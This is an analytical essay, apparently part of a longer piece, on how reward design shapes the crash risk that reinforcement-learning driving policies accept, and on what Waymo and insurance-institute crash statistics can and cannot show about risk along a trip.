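If the car waits 5 seconds for a safe gap, every later reward arrives 50 steps later, and the drive is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.5, or 0.30. If it goes now and crashes with probability p, the expected value is (1 − p) × 0.5 − p × 2. Going is better as long as p is below 7.9%. For a crash penalty K and a wait of w steps, the highest crash probability at which going pays is

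p* = V(1 − γʷ) / (V + K)

This assumes that waiting carries no risk and omits small rewards for moving and for keeping to the lane, which together total about a tenth of the waypoint reward. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of driving on | Cost of waiting | Highest accepted crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 7.9% |
| Crash penalty of 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.0% |
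| Waypoints worth 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 13% |
| Discount factor of 0.999 | 5.00 | 0.24 | 3.5% |
| Wait of 20 seconds | 0.50 | 0.43 | 17% |
| No crash penalty, but a crash ends the drive | 0.50 | 0.20 | 39% |

A discount factor closer to one makes the policy more careful, because the future reward lost in a crash then counts for more. In the last row, V cancels out of the formula, so increasing the reward for progress would not change the accepted risk.

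Speed has a weak effect in this reward. The penalty for a collision rises from 2 at 10 m/s to 3 at 20 m/s, although the car's kinetic energy quadruples. The accepted risk falls only from 7.9% to 5.6%.

These percentages are upper limits. A policy can usually reduce the risk in ways that lose less reward than stopping for 5 seconds, such as slowing down a little, and a policy that maximises reward will use them. The limits matter when going and waiting are the only options.

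### The same choice at every junction

The risk a policy accepts when it takes a gap in traffic does not depend on the distance already driven, so the chance of a crash grows along the route even if the steering never drifts. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 8% per gap, they average 4%. A route with ten such gaps then has a 34% chance of a crash, and a route with thirty has a 71% chance.

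Jaeger and colleagues used a similar calculation to check the published results of Think2Drive, another planner trained by reinforcement learning. It reportedly handled 84% of individual CARLA scenarios and had a driving score of 56.8 on what its developers called the official test routes. CARLA's long routes contain roughly 90 scenarios each. Jaeger and colleagues simulated 10,000 such drives, assuming independent outcomes and a penalty factor of 0.65 per failure, and got an average of 14 infractions and a score of 0.6. They concluded that the reported score was unlikely to have come from the unmodified long routes.

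The reward can make a policy accept less risk near the destination. If only one waypoint remains, 2.5 seconds ahead, a delay postpones little reward, while the crash penalty is unchanged. In the example, the accepted risk falls from 7.9% to 3.5%. With a discount factor of 0.99, this happens only in roughly the last 20 seconds, so it hardly changes the total risk of a long drive.

### Short episodes and long drives

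Training episodes are usually short. In Tartu, they last 20, 30 or 40 seconds, so a policy never trains on a half-hour drive. If training counted only the rewards up to the cut-off, a policy would receive no penalty for driving towards a stationary lorry as long as the episode ended before the impact.

Bootstrapping corrects this. Alongside the policy, a second output of the network learns to estimate the value V(s) of being in situation s, meaning the discounted reward that the policy can expect from there on. When the time limit cuts off an episode after n more steps, training credits the policy with

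r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The last term estimates the reward from the rest of the drive. If the car would hit the lorry 2 seconds after the cut-off, an accurate estimate includes a discounted penalty of about 1.6, and the policy learns to brake. The estimate comes from other episodes that passed through similar situations. Those episodes also ended with estimates, so information about a distant event can pass back through many short episodes. A real crash still ends the drive without an estimate, since there is no further reward to collect.

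Bootstrapping matters more when the discount factor is close to one. With a factor of 0.999, the example policy should accept a 3.5% risk. Without bootstrapping, it should accept 11% when 5 seconds remain, because a crash then forfeits little future reward. With a factor of 0.99, the accepted risk rises only from 7.9% to 9%.

Jaeger and colleagues had a related problem in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Its runs always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. Once the car has arrived, a reward for progress gives it no reason to keep avoiding collisions, so the team added a small constant reward for every moment it continued to drive safely.

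Short episodes can prepare a policy for long drives only if they cover the situations that long drives produce. A traffic jam that takes ten minutes to form may never appear in a 40-second episode. However, the Tartu policy with a Transformer network has no memory of earlier steps, so apart from an input for the number of waypoints left, it cannot distinguish the first kilometre from the fortieth. Its hazard can rise along a route only if the car gets into worse situations as it goes.

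### How older rewards priced a crash

Early rewards for driving tolerated far more crashes than we would accept from human drivers. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and closely examined the rewards in ten of them. For nine of these rewards, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives normally and crashes halfway to its destination, and seven gave the crashing car the higher total.

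They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving earned less than staying parked. If p is the share of successful trips at this break-even point and L the length of a trip, the distance per collision is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × L

where the 0.5 accounts for the half trip before each crash. For a reward of r per kilometre and a crash penalty K, with nothing for staying parked, this simplifies to K / r. To break even at one crash per 100,000 km, the penalty would have to equal the reward for 100,000 km of progress.

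Knox and colleagues compared the results with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. A policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would have been acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

The reward in the example above also does badly on this test. At 10 m/s it gives 5 points per kilometre, so a penalty of 2 cancels the reward for 400 m of driving. However, the break-even point shows only the trade-off that the reward allows between crashes and distance. A policy that learns to avoid crashes with little loss of reward will crash much less often, as the Tartu policies did.

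Setting a huge crash penalty from the start can also fail. If a policy early in training crashes every 200 m, it earns 1 point from waypoints between crashes and loses 2 points per crash, so it scores higher by not moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

Of the 19 papers, 13 also used reward shaping, which gives extra reward for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Shaping speeds up learning but can discourage a necessary swerve. Only one of the ten closely examined papers fully described its reward, discount factor, rules for ending a drive and step length. The accepted crash risk depends on all four, so readers cannot calculate it from the other nine papers.

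### A simple reward against a shaped one

CaRL tests whether a policy needs reward shaping at all. Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier planner for CARLA. Roach's reward compares the car's speed, position and direction at each step with ideal values set by hand-written rules. At a red light, the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car collects reward there without risk. Some policies learned to wait at green lights until the next red. Most later stopped waiting but still slowed down as they approached green lights.

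CaRL's reward at each step is

rₜ = RCₜ × (product of the soft penalties) − T

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and costs T = 1. The car can collect only 100 points on a route, so waiting at a light earns nothing. The main cost of a crash is the progress that the car can no longer make.

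Jaeger and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train policies with each reward for 10 million simulation steps. They varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of steps each network update averages over. The table gives driving scores on Longest6 v2, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (shaped) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
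| CaRL (simple) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the policy trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, which earned it high rewards for position and direction. Larger batches make it practical to train on many simulators at once. CaRL scored 64 after 300 million steps, while Roach scored 22 with its original settings. When each reward was used with its better batch size, CaRL's simple reward led by only 4 points, so most of CaRL's lead comes from the extra training that its reward made possible.

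CaRL still had 0.36 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, compared with 0.43 for an imitation-trained planner, PlanT. Neither rate shows whether the risk rose along the route. In the planner comparison described earlier, CaRL's estimated infraction rate per junction was lower on long routes than on short ones.

Reinforcement learning did not prevent shortcuts either. Early versions of CaRL received a map with the planned route drawn on it and followed that line even where the reward allowed other lanes, sometimes changing lanes into other cars because the line did. Jaeger and colleagues then drew the line only inside junctions and extended the policy's view. Vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91 per kilometre, but the car took wrong turns, and its driving score fell from 41 to 31 before the longer training. Missing motorway exits remained one of CaRL's two main failures, along with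 being hit by cars that ran red lights.

### Gigaflow

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely by self-play, with copies of the same network controlling all the moving road users. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. In under ten days, the policy covered 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving. It received the positions of roads and nearby vehicles directly, without cameras, and was trained without recordings of human drivers.

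The reward has terms for:

- reaching waypoints and the final goal
- collisions and leaving the road
- harsh acceleration
- position and direction in the lane
- moving forward, and reversing
- crossing a stop line at a red light
- time, except while the car is stationary

Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for most of these terms, and the network receives those weights as input. Some drivers therefore put avoiding collisions ahead of almost everything else, while others run red lights or drive against the traffic. After training, an engineer can choose the weights without retraining the network.

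Discounting can also make it worthwhile for a car to run a long red light. Suppose the penalty for running a red light in the earlier example is 0.3. Waiting 5 seconds lowers the discounted reward by 0.20, so the car stops, but waiting 10 seconds lowers it by 0.32, so the car runs the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to 10 seconds so that cars with a strong penalty for running them would never gain by doing so. They report that the policy also waits at the longer lights in benchmarks.

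Gigaflow's driving scores on three sets of CARLA routes were between 92 and 99. It also scored 93.8 on nuPlan and 99.2 on Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars. CaRL reached 93.1 on the same nuPlan test after training on about a thousandth as many samples. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the Waymax test gave Gigaflow the lane the human driver had used, which may have made the task easier.

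The best-known result is that Gigaflow drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, per incident, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this in their own simulator, where every other driver was a copy of the same policy. For the test, they set all the drivers to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances to the cars' motion, and let the policy act more often than in training. The test included dense traffic and long drives, but no camera errors or human drivers.

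The same policy collided far more often in other traffic. On Longest6, it hit another vehicle once every 12.5 km. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team classified only five as both avoidable and the policy's fault, and most of the rest came from erratic simulated cars or scenes that began with vehicles overlapping. Each scene covers less than 100 m, so even those five amount to at least one collision per 880 km. The Waymax scenes contain recorded merges, turns and encounters with pedestrians, which may be harder than average driving. Still, the gap between 880 km and 3 million km suggests that the 3 million km figure depends heavily on the other drivers being copies of the policy.

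Later papers describe the same limitation. *SHRED* (2026) notes that all of Gigaflow's road users share one model of motion and one way of choosing goals, and *TerraZero* (2026) adds that Gigaflow's maps are synthetic. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play may behave in ways that human drivers cannot predict. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), self-play policies trained for up to 100 billion steps collided at different rates among other self-play policies than in rule-based traffic. More training alone did not close the gap, though the paper describes Gigaflow's random reward weights as an effective remedy.

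### The attempted reproduction in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues used a similar method, with the eventual aim of driving a real car in Tartu. They trained a Transformer and a network called Deep Sets, which is closer to Gigaflow's design. For the tests, they set every penalty to its maximum. The table gives the Transformer's results on the same three sets of CARLA routes.

| Routes | Driving score, Transformer | Driving score, Gigaflow | Route completion, Transformer | Vehicle collisions per km, Transformer | Vehicle collisions per km, Gigaflow |
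|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes | 29 | 93 | 84% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| LAV | 17 | 99 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 23 | 92 | 67% | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The Transformer hit other vehicles about as often as Gigaflow did, so its low scores must have other causes, the largest of which is running red lights. On Longest6, it ran 2.8 red lights per kilometre and drove about 1 km per route. CARLA's older rules multiply the score by 0.7 for each red light run. If these infractions occur at random, the average penalty factor from red lights alone is 0.43, close to the measured 0.44 for all infractions together.

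Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light infractions. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. Their training reward penalises a car only for touching the stop line while the light is red, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction. The policy followed the rule it was trained on. Without these infractions, its Longest6 score would roughly double, to the mid-40s.

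The other 16% come from a fault in the reward. The stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This avoided the penalty but was more dangerous than running the light. A penalty for being in the junction against a red light would remove this incentive.

The reward has no term for stop signs because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from the more common yield signs, and the team did not want the car to stop where it only had to yield. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% occurred when the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, it yielded but stopped in the wrong place. Only the remaining 14%, in which it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation, bear directly on crash risk.

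The policy does not seem to have learned what yield lines mean. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, both driven by the policy. None ended in a collision, but the car with priority gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the lines changed who yielded in only one encounter. Two copies of the policy can avoid colliding without following the lines, but a human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

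The Transformer also stopped in the middle of tight turns that it had room to complete. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar map caused this, since they trained only in Tartu, while Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It trained self-play policies on different numbers of maps and tested them in rule-based traffic. The at-fault collision rate fell from 42.8% with 10 training maps to 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.8% with 50,000. However, these figures measure collisions rather than stalled turns, and a map of a whole city may contain as much variety as many smaller ones.

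Cars also got stuck when the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic. Both cars braked and neither gave way, whereas in self-play the other driver might have made room. Wrong turns ended many runs as well, often when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint.

Tartu's networks and training differ from Gigaflow's in too many ways to attribute the gap in scores to any one difference, so these results do not show that Gigaflow's method fails. The Tartu networks have about 0.6 million parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving and Deep Sets on 630, while Gigaflow trained on 9,500. The maps, the rewards and the way the cars respond to steering also differ.

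### Experiments that vary the reward

None of these studies both varies the reward and measures failures against distance. The CaRL experiment compares two rewards by their average scores, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compares a simple reward with a more complex one over the course of training.

The Tartu study comes closest, because every simulated driver has its own penalty weights. Near the end of the Transformer's training, at least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% of random pairs. Both vehicles had weights that low in 8% of collisions, compared with 1% of all pairs. This fits the accepted-risk formula. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is only 0.2 and the collision does not end the drive, so the example policy would take almost any gap to save 5 seconds.

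Stronger penalties do not always help. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty's weight above 0.25 did not lower the rate further. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a moderate penalty is enough because a driver gains little by hitting the edge of the road. By the same reasoning, raising the collision penalty should matter most at junctions and merges, where waiting slows the car's progress.

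An engineer could run the missing experiment on the same network by setting one car's collision weight to 0.5 and then to 1, keeping the other drivers' weights fixed, and recording the distance to the first crash on long routes. In the example, this change lowers the accepted risk from 13% to 7.9% at every junction. If accepted risk explains most crashes, the hazard should fall by a similar proportion at every distance. If the hazard rises along the route at both settings, something other than the collision weight must be causing the rise.

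## Crash records from public roads

Robotaxis have driven far enough on public roads to give crash rates for real traffic. The largest body of data comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. These data reflect the safety of the whole service, which depends on the hardware, maintenance and remote staff as well as the learned policy. When the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. The crash counts below don't separate the errors of trained networks from other failures, so they can't show how much of a fleet's safety comes from learning.

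### Waymo's crash rates

In September 2026, Waymo released figures for its driverless cars up to the end of June. The cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
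|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row works out to one injury crash per 2.4 million km. If the risk is the same on every kilometre, a 10 km trip has about a 1 in 240,000 chance of an injury crash. The rates include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever caused it. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

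The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts, and excludes motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because police receive no report of about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human injury-crash rate would be 2.56 per million miles and the difference would shrink from 82% to 74%.

A common objection is that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say the comparison mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that compared its cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.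 The age of the other cars is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, although drivers of newer cars can also be distracted.

### An independent count

In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made their own comparison. They used the reports of automated-vehicle crashes that companies have had to file since 2021 with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. At first, companies had to report almost any physical contact. The researchers read the description of each incident up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 incidents.

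A Waymo car without a human driver was involved in 64 of those 159. Over about 50 million miles, that is a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%).

Both comparisons find lower crash rates for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, but their estimates of the human rate can differ widely. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Its extra weight on dense districts probably explains much of the rest, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. The rates for Waymo's own cars, 0.31 and 0.67, are closer, and they differ partly because the two comparisons cover different periods and define a crash differently. The estimated reduction is therefore 76% in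 Teoh and colleagues' comparison and 90% in Waymo's.

Raw counts of reported crashes are much harder to interpret. Infobae, citing federal records, reports that Waymo's cars had 797 crashes in six months. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total mileage as 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so the fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the next half-year. That is about 8 crashes per million miles, a dozen times the rate of injury crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. NHTSA also raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so a fall in the raw count after that date could mean only that companies had fewer minor contacts to report.

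### Crashes at intersections

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type. The table gives the number over all 271.3 million miles for the main types.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
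| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Intersections account for about 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's. The research policies that failed so many simulated turns therefore seem a poor guide to this fleet. But the figures compare Waymo's cars with people, who crash at intersections often, and they give crashes per mile driven rather than per turn, so they don't show that intersections are easy for the cars.

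Teoh and colleagues also found a large reduction at intersections, though a smaller one. Broadside and angled collisions were 61% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers, with an interval from 41% to 74%. Their count includes crashes without injuries, which may partly explain why the reduction is smaller.

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, usually with the Waymo car in front. In the two-vehicle rear-end collisions that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead twice and was hit from behind 13 times. Its rate of hitting another vehicle was 91% below the human rate. Its rate of being hit was 40% below the human rate, but that 40% difference could be due to chance.

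A car in traffic can be hit from behind for as long as it drives, so these crashes should add up with distance or time even if the policy's errors don't compound. The policy can still contribute by braking unexpectedly. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a case in which an automated car brakes hard for a pedestrian and the car behind hits it.

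### Matched studies of turning

An older, widely cited result seems to contradict the low intersection rates. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, collected data on 1,099 crashes of highly automated vehicles, 1,001 of cars with driver assistance and about 35,000 of ordinary cars. They matched crashes under similar conditions and calculated odds ratios for the highly automated vehicles relative to human drivers.

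| Circumstance of the crash | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 |
| Turning | 1.99 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 |
| Rain | 0.34 |
| Broadside collision | 0.17 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret the second row as roughly double the likelihood of a crash when an automated vehicle turns. But their data include only crashes, not the turns that went well. The odds ratio shows that turning crashes are a larger share of the automated vehicles' crashes, which can happen even if turning has become safer.

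Suppose human drivers have 20 turning crashes and 80 other crashes over some distance, and an automated fleet has 10 turning crashes and 20 others over the same distance. The odds that a crash involves a turn are 20/80, or 0.25, for the human drivers and 10/20, or 0.5, for the fleet. The odds ratio of the fleet to the human drivers is 2, although the fleet has half as many turning crashes as they do.

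Other features of the data could affect the result. The automated vehicles drove mainly in cities, where turns are frequent, and human test drivers were sometimes in control when they crashed. A human was driving in 72% of the 67 crashes in which an automated vehicle hit the back of another car. The figure for dawn and dusk also depends heavily on the matching. Before matching, 3.5% of the crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the crashes of human-driven vehicles.

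Some of the turning crashes may be rear-end crashes, since a cautious car can surprise the driver behind it. In *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021), the odds of a rear-end crash were 67% higher for turning than for driving straight when the test car drove itself, and 30% higher when a human drove it.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used newer data to compare the mix of crash types in driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. A language model classified the incident descriptions in the federal reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large among the driverless crashes as among the human ones, depending on how serious an incident had to be to count. Between 79% and nearly 100% of the driverless crashes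 were Waymo's, so the result is weak evidence about other companies.

The classification is a weak point, because the federal reports don't contain enough information to check this category. As a cautious alternative, Jang counted every crash between vehicles in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn. This raised the ratio to between 0.57 and 0.76. It exceeded 1 only after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate, or counted vehicles with unclear movements as turning.

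Jang doesn't try to reconcile these results with those of Abdel-Aty and Ding, since the vehicles, periods and definitions of turning all differ. The counts with known mileage are better evidence of the risk per mile, and they show far fewer intersection crashes than for human drivers. None of these studies gives the risk per turn.

### One average for the whole trip

A fleet's crash rate per million miles applies to every point of a trip only if the crash risk per mile is constant throughout. Otherwise, the rate is an average of the risk at each distance into the trip, weighted by the miles the fleet drove at that distance.

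Two fleets that drive only 10-mile trips could publish the same rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles but have different risks on longer trips. The first fleet's hazard could be constant throughout each trip, while the second's could start at zero and rise by 0.134 crashes per million miles with each mile of the trip, which also averages 0.67 over 10 miles. If both fleets began to drive 50-mile trips and these patterns continued, the first fleet's rate would stay at 0.67 while the second's would rise to 3.35.

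The hazard at each mile of the trip would distinguish the two fleets, but none of the fleet studies discussed here reports it. Waymo groups its crashes by outcome, city and type, and reports its mileage by location. Teoh and colleagues can calculate rates only for Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage and the others publish little or none.

A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's trips are short. In the first half of 2026, the fleet drove nearly 4 million miles a week, and Infobae reports more than 500,000 paid trips a week. That works out to at most about 8 miles (13 km) per trip, including miles driven without a passenger. But each car continues from one trip to the next, and with about 4,000 cars in the fleet, each covers around 140 miles a day on average.

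The starting point for measuring distance therefore has to match the explanation being tested. A human driver's fatigue might depend on hours at the wheel. In an automated car, a sensor calibration fault could build up from the moment the car leaves its depot, while a steering error might last only from one bend to the next. Trips of 13 km are long enough for steering errors to compound, since the simulated cars described earlier removed most of a sideways error within a few tens of metres. But a single fleet average can't show whether they do.

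### Low-mileage drivers

Even with crashes broken down by trip length, differences between roads could be mistaken for an effect of distance. Among human drivers, people who drive little tend to have more crashes per mile than people who drive a lot, partly because they use different roads. High-mileage drivers usually do much of their driving on motorways, which have no junctions or oncoming traffic, while someone who drives only to the shops and back meets both on nearly every mile.

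Suppose every driver has 4 crashes per million miles on local streets and 1 on motorways. A low-mileage driver who does 90% of their miles on local streets averages 3.7 crashes per million miles, while a high-mileage driver who does 30% there averages 1.9. The low-mileage driver appears about twice as dangerous, though both are equally safe on the same type of road. Road mix may not fully explain the higher crash rates of low-mileage drivers, who may also be out of practice or in poor health.

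The same thing can happen with trips. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If most short trips were in San Francisco and most long ones in Phoenix, pooling the two cities would make the risk per mile appear to fall with trip length. The mixture of easy and dangerous routes described at the start has this effect too. To avoid this, an analyst would have to compare long and short trips over the same roads, ideally at the same time of day.

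### Software updates and new service areas

The cars and their routes also change over the years as crashes accumulate. Waymo pools all its software releases because separating the miles by release would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison. More than a third of the miles come from the first half of 2026, so the average mainly reflects recent versions.

Suppose an early release has 1 injury crash per million miles and serves a small area with 5-mile trips. A later release has 0.5 per million miles and serves a larger area with 10-mile trips. In the pooled data, long trips have half the risk per mile of short ones, although the risk doesn't change along the trip under either release. If the risk did rise along each trip, an improvement of this size between releases could hide it.

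Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Better software could explain the drop, but so could a different mix of streets or, with only 16 crashes in 2023, chance.

Long trips are also likely to be under-represented. Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, because the company has driven too few motorway miles for a separate result. In May 2026 it paused motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The low rates therefore can't be assumed to apply to a 200 km motorway journey, which has fewer junctions but much higher speeds.

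### Supervised cars and takeovers

NHTSA also collects crash reports for driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises and must be ready to take over. Most of these reports concern Tesla's cars. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this to the size of Tesla's fleet rather than to a higher risk per mile. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing the distance driven with the system switched on. Tesla's robotaxi service opened in 2025, so it is also missing from the comparisons by Teoh and colleagues and by Jang, which end in 2024.

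Even if the mileage were known, a supervised car's crash rate would depend on both the driver and the system. If the system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver catches 99 out of 100, the car crashes once per 100,000 km. A system that makes ten times as many mistakes would have the same crash rate with a driver who catches 999 out of 1,000.

California has long required companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, in which the system hands over control or the test driver takes it. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite an analysis of early reports, which found that system failures caused 56% of disengagements and the driver initiated 27%. Disengagement reports include mistakes that did not lead to a crash, but the number of disengagements also depends on how cautious the test drivers are and what their company tells them to do.

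A takeover ends the observation before anyone knows whether the car would have crashed. Drivers often intervene because they expect trouble, so many takeovers distort a survival curve in the same way as the timeouts discussed earlier. Counting those takeovers as drives that ended safely underestimates the crash risk, and counting them all as crashes overestimates it. Replaying the moments after each takeover in a simulator would give a better estimate if the simulated traffic reacts realistically.

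Takeovers also limit how far errors can build up. If takeovers occur at random, once every 50 km on average, only 1.8% of drives reach 200 km without one. A rise in crash risk that began after 150 km would hardly appear in such data, because the human would nearly always have taken over before then.

Driverless cars have no supervisor on board, but Waymo's cars can request information from a remote worker in unusual situations, which Waymo says has helped it expand safely. Some long drives without a crash may therefore include situations the car could not have resolved without human help. An analysis of long autonomous drives would need the times of these requests as well as the times of crashes.

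Older studies of supervised test cars found that crashes rise with mileage. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which covered 12 accidents in California, found a correlation of 0.73 between a company's monthly accidents and its autonomous miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found a similarly strong relationship in San Francisco between late 2019 and 2022. A constant risk per mile would produce this pattern, but so would a risk that rose during every drive, because a company that doubled its number of drives would have about twice as many crashes in either case.

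*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (2017) calculated one crash per 42,017 miles for the test cars and one per roughly 500,000 miles for conventional vehicles. The comparison is unfair to the test cars because their operators had to report any damage, while human drivers usually report only larger damage. These older rates are also a poor guide to the crash risk of a current fleet.

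### Zero crashes in n miles

The safest records are the hardest to turn into a rate. If a fleet has r crashes per mile on average and crashes are independent, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n miles without a crash, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3 / n

The police reports Waymo obtained show no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its five areas. The table gives the bound for those three areas.

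| Area | Miles driven | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper limit, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

All three areas have a measured reduction of 100%, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly. In Los Angeles, the true rate is very probably less than a third of the human one. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record. Austin is borderline, because the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the kind Waymo uses, is about 3.7/n, where n is the distance driven, and this almost equals the human benchmark there.

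Comparing fatal crash rates requires even more driving. From the counts by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. A fleet would need to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles of that study, and human drivers would be expected to have about one over that distance. If a fleet has one fatal crash, the upper limit on its rate rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, and the distance needed rises to 215 million miles. Tucson.com reports a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

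Popov and colleagues note that proving tolerable accident rates by driving alone would take so much accident-free operation that it is widely considered unaffordable. Companies instead begin with a small fleet and expand it if nothing unexpected happens, so they gather the evidence while people on the road are already exposed to the risk.

The bound is much weaker for one part of a trip, because only the miles driven in that part count. Suppose that 1% of Waymo's 271 million miles came after the fiftieth mile of a trip. Even with no injury crashes in those 2.7 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.1 per million miles, well above the fleet's average of 0.67. The expected number of injury crashes would be about two at the average rate and about four at twice that rate, which is too small a difference to detect a doubling of the risk with any confidence. Minor collisions are more frequent,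 so a doubling could be detected sooner by counting them, provided that their rate changes with distance in the same way as the rate of injury crashes.
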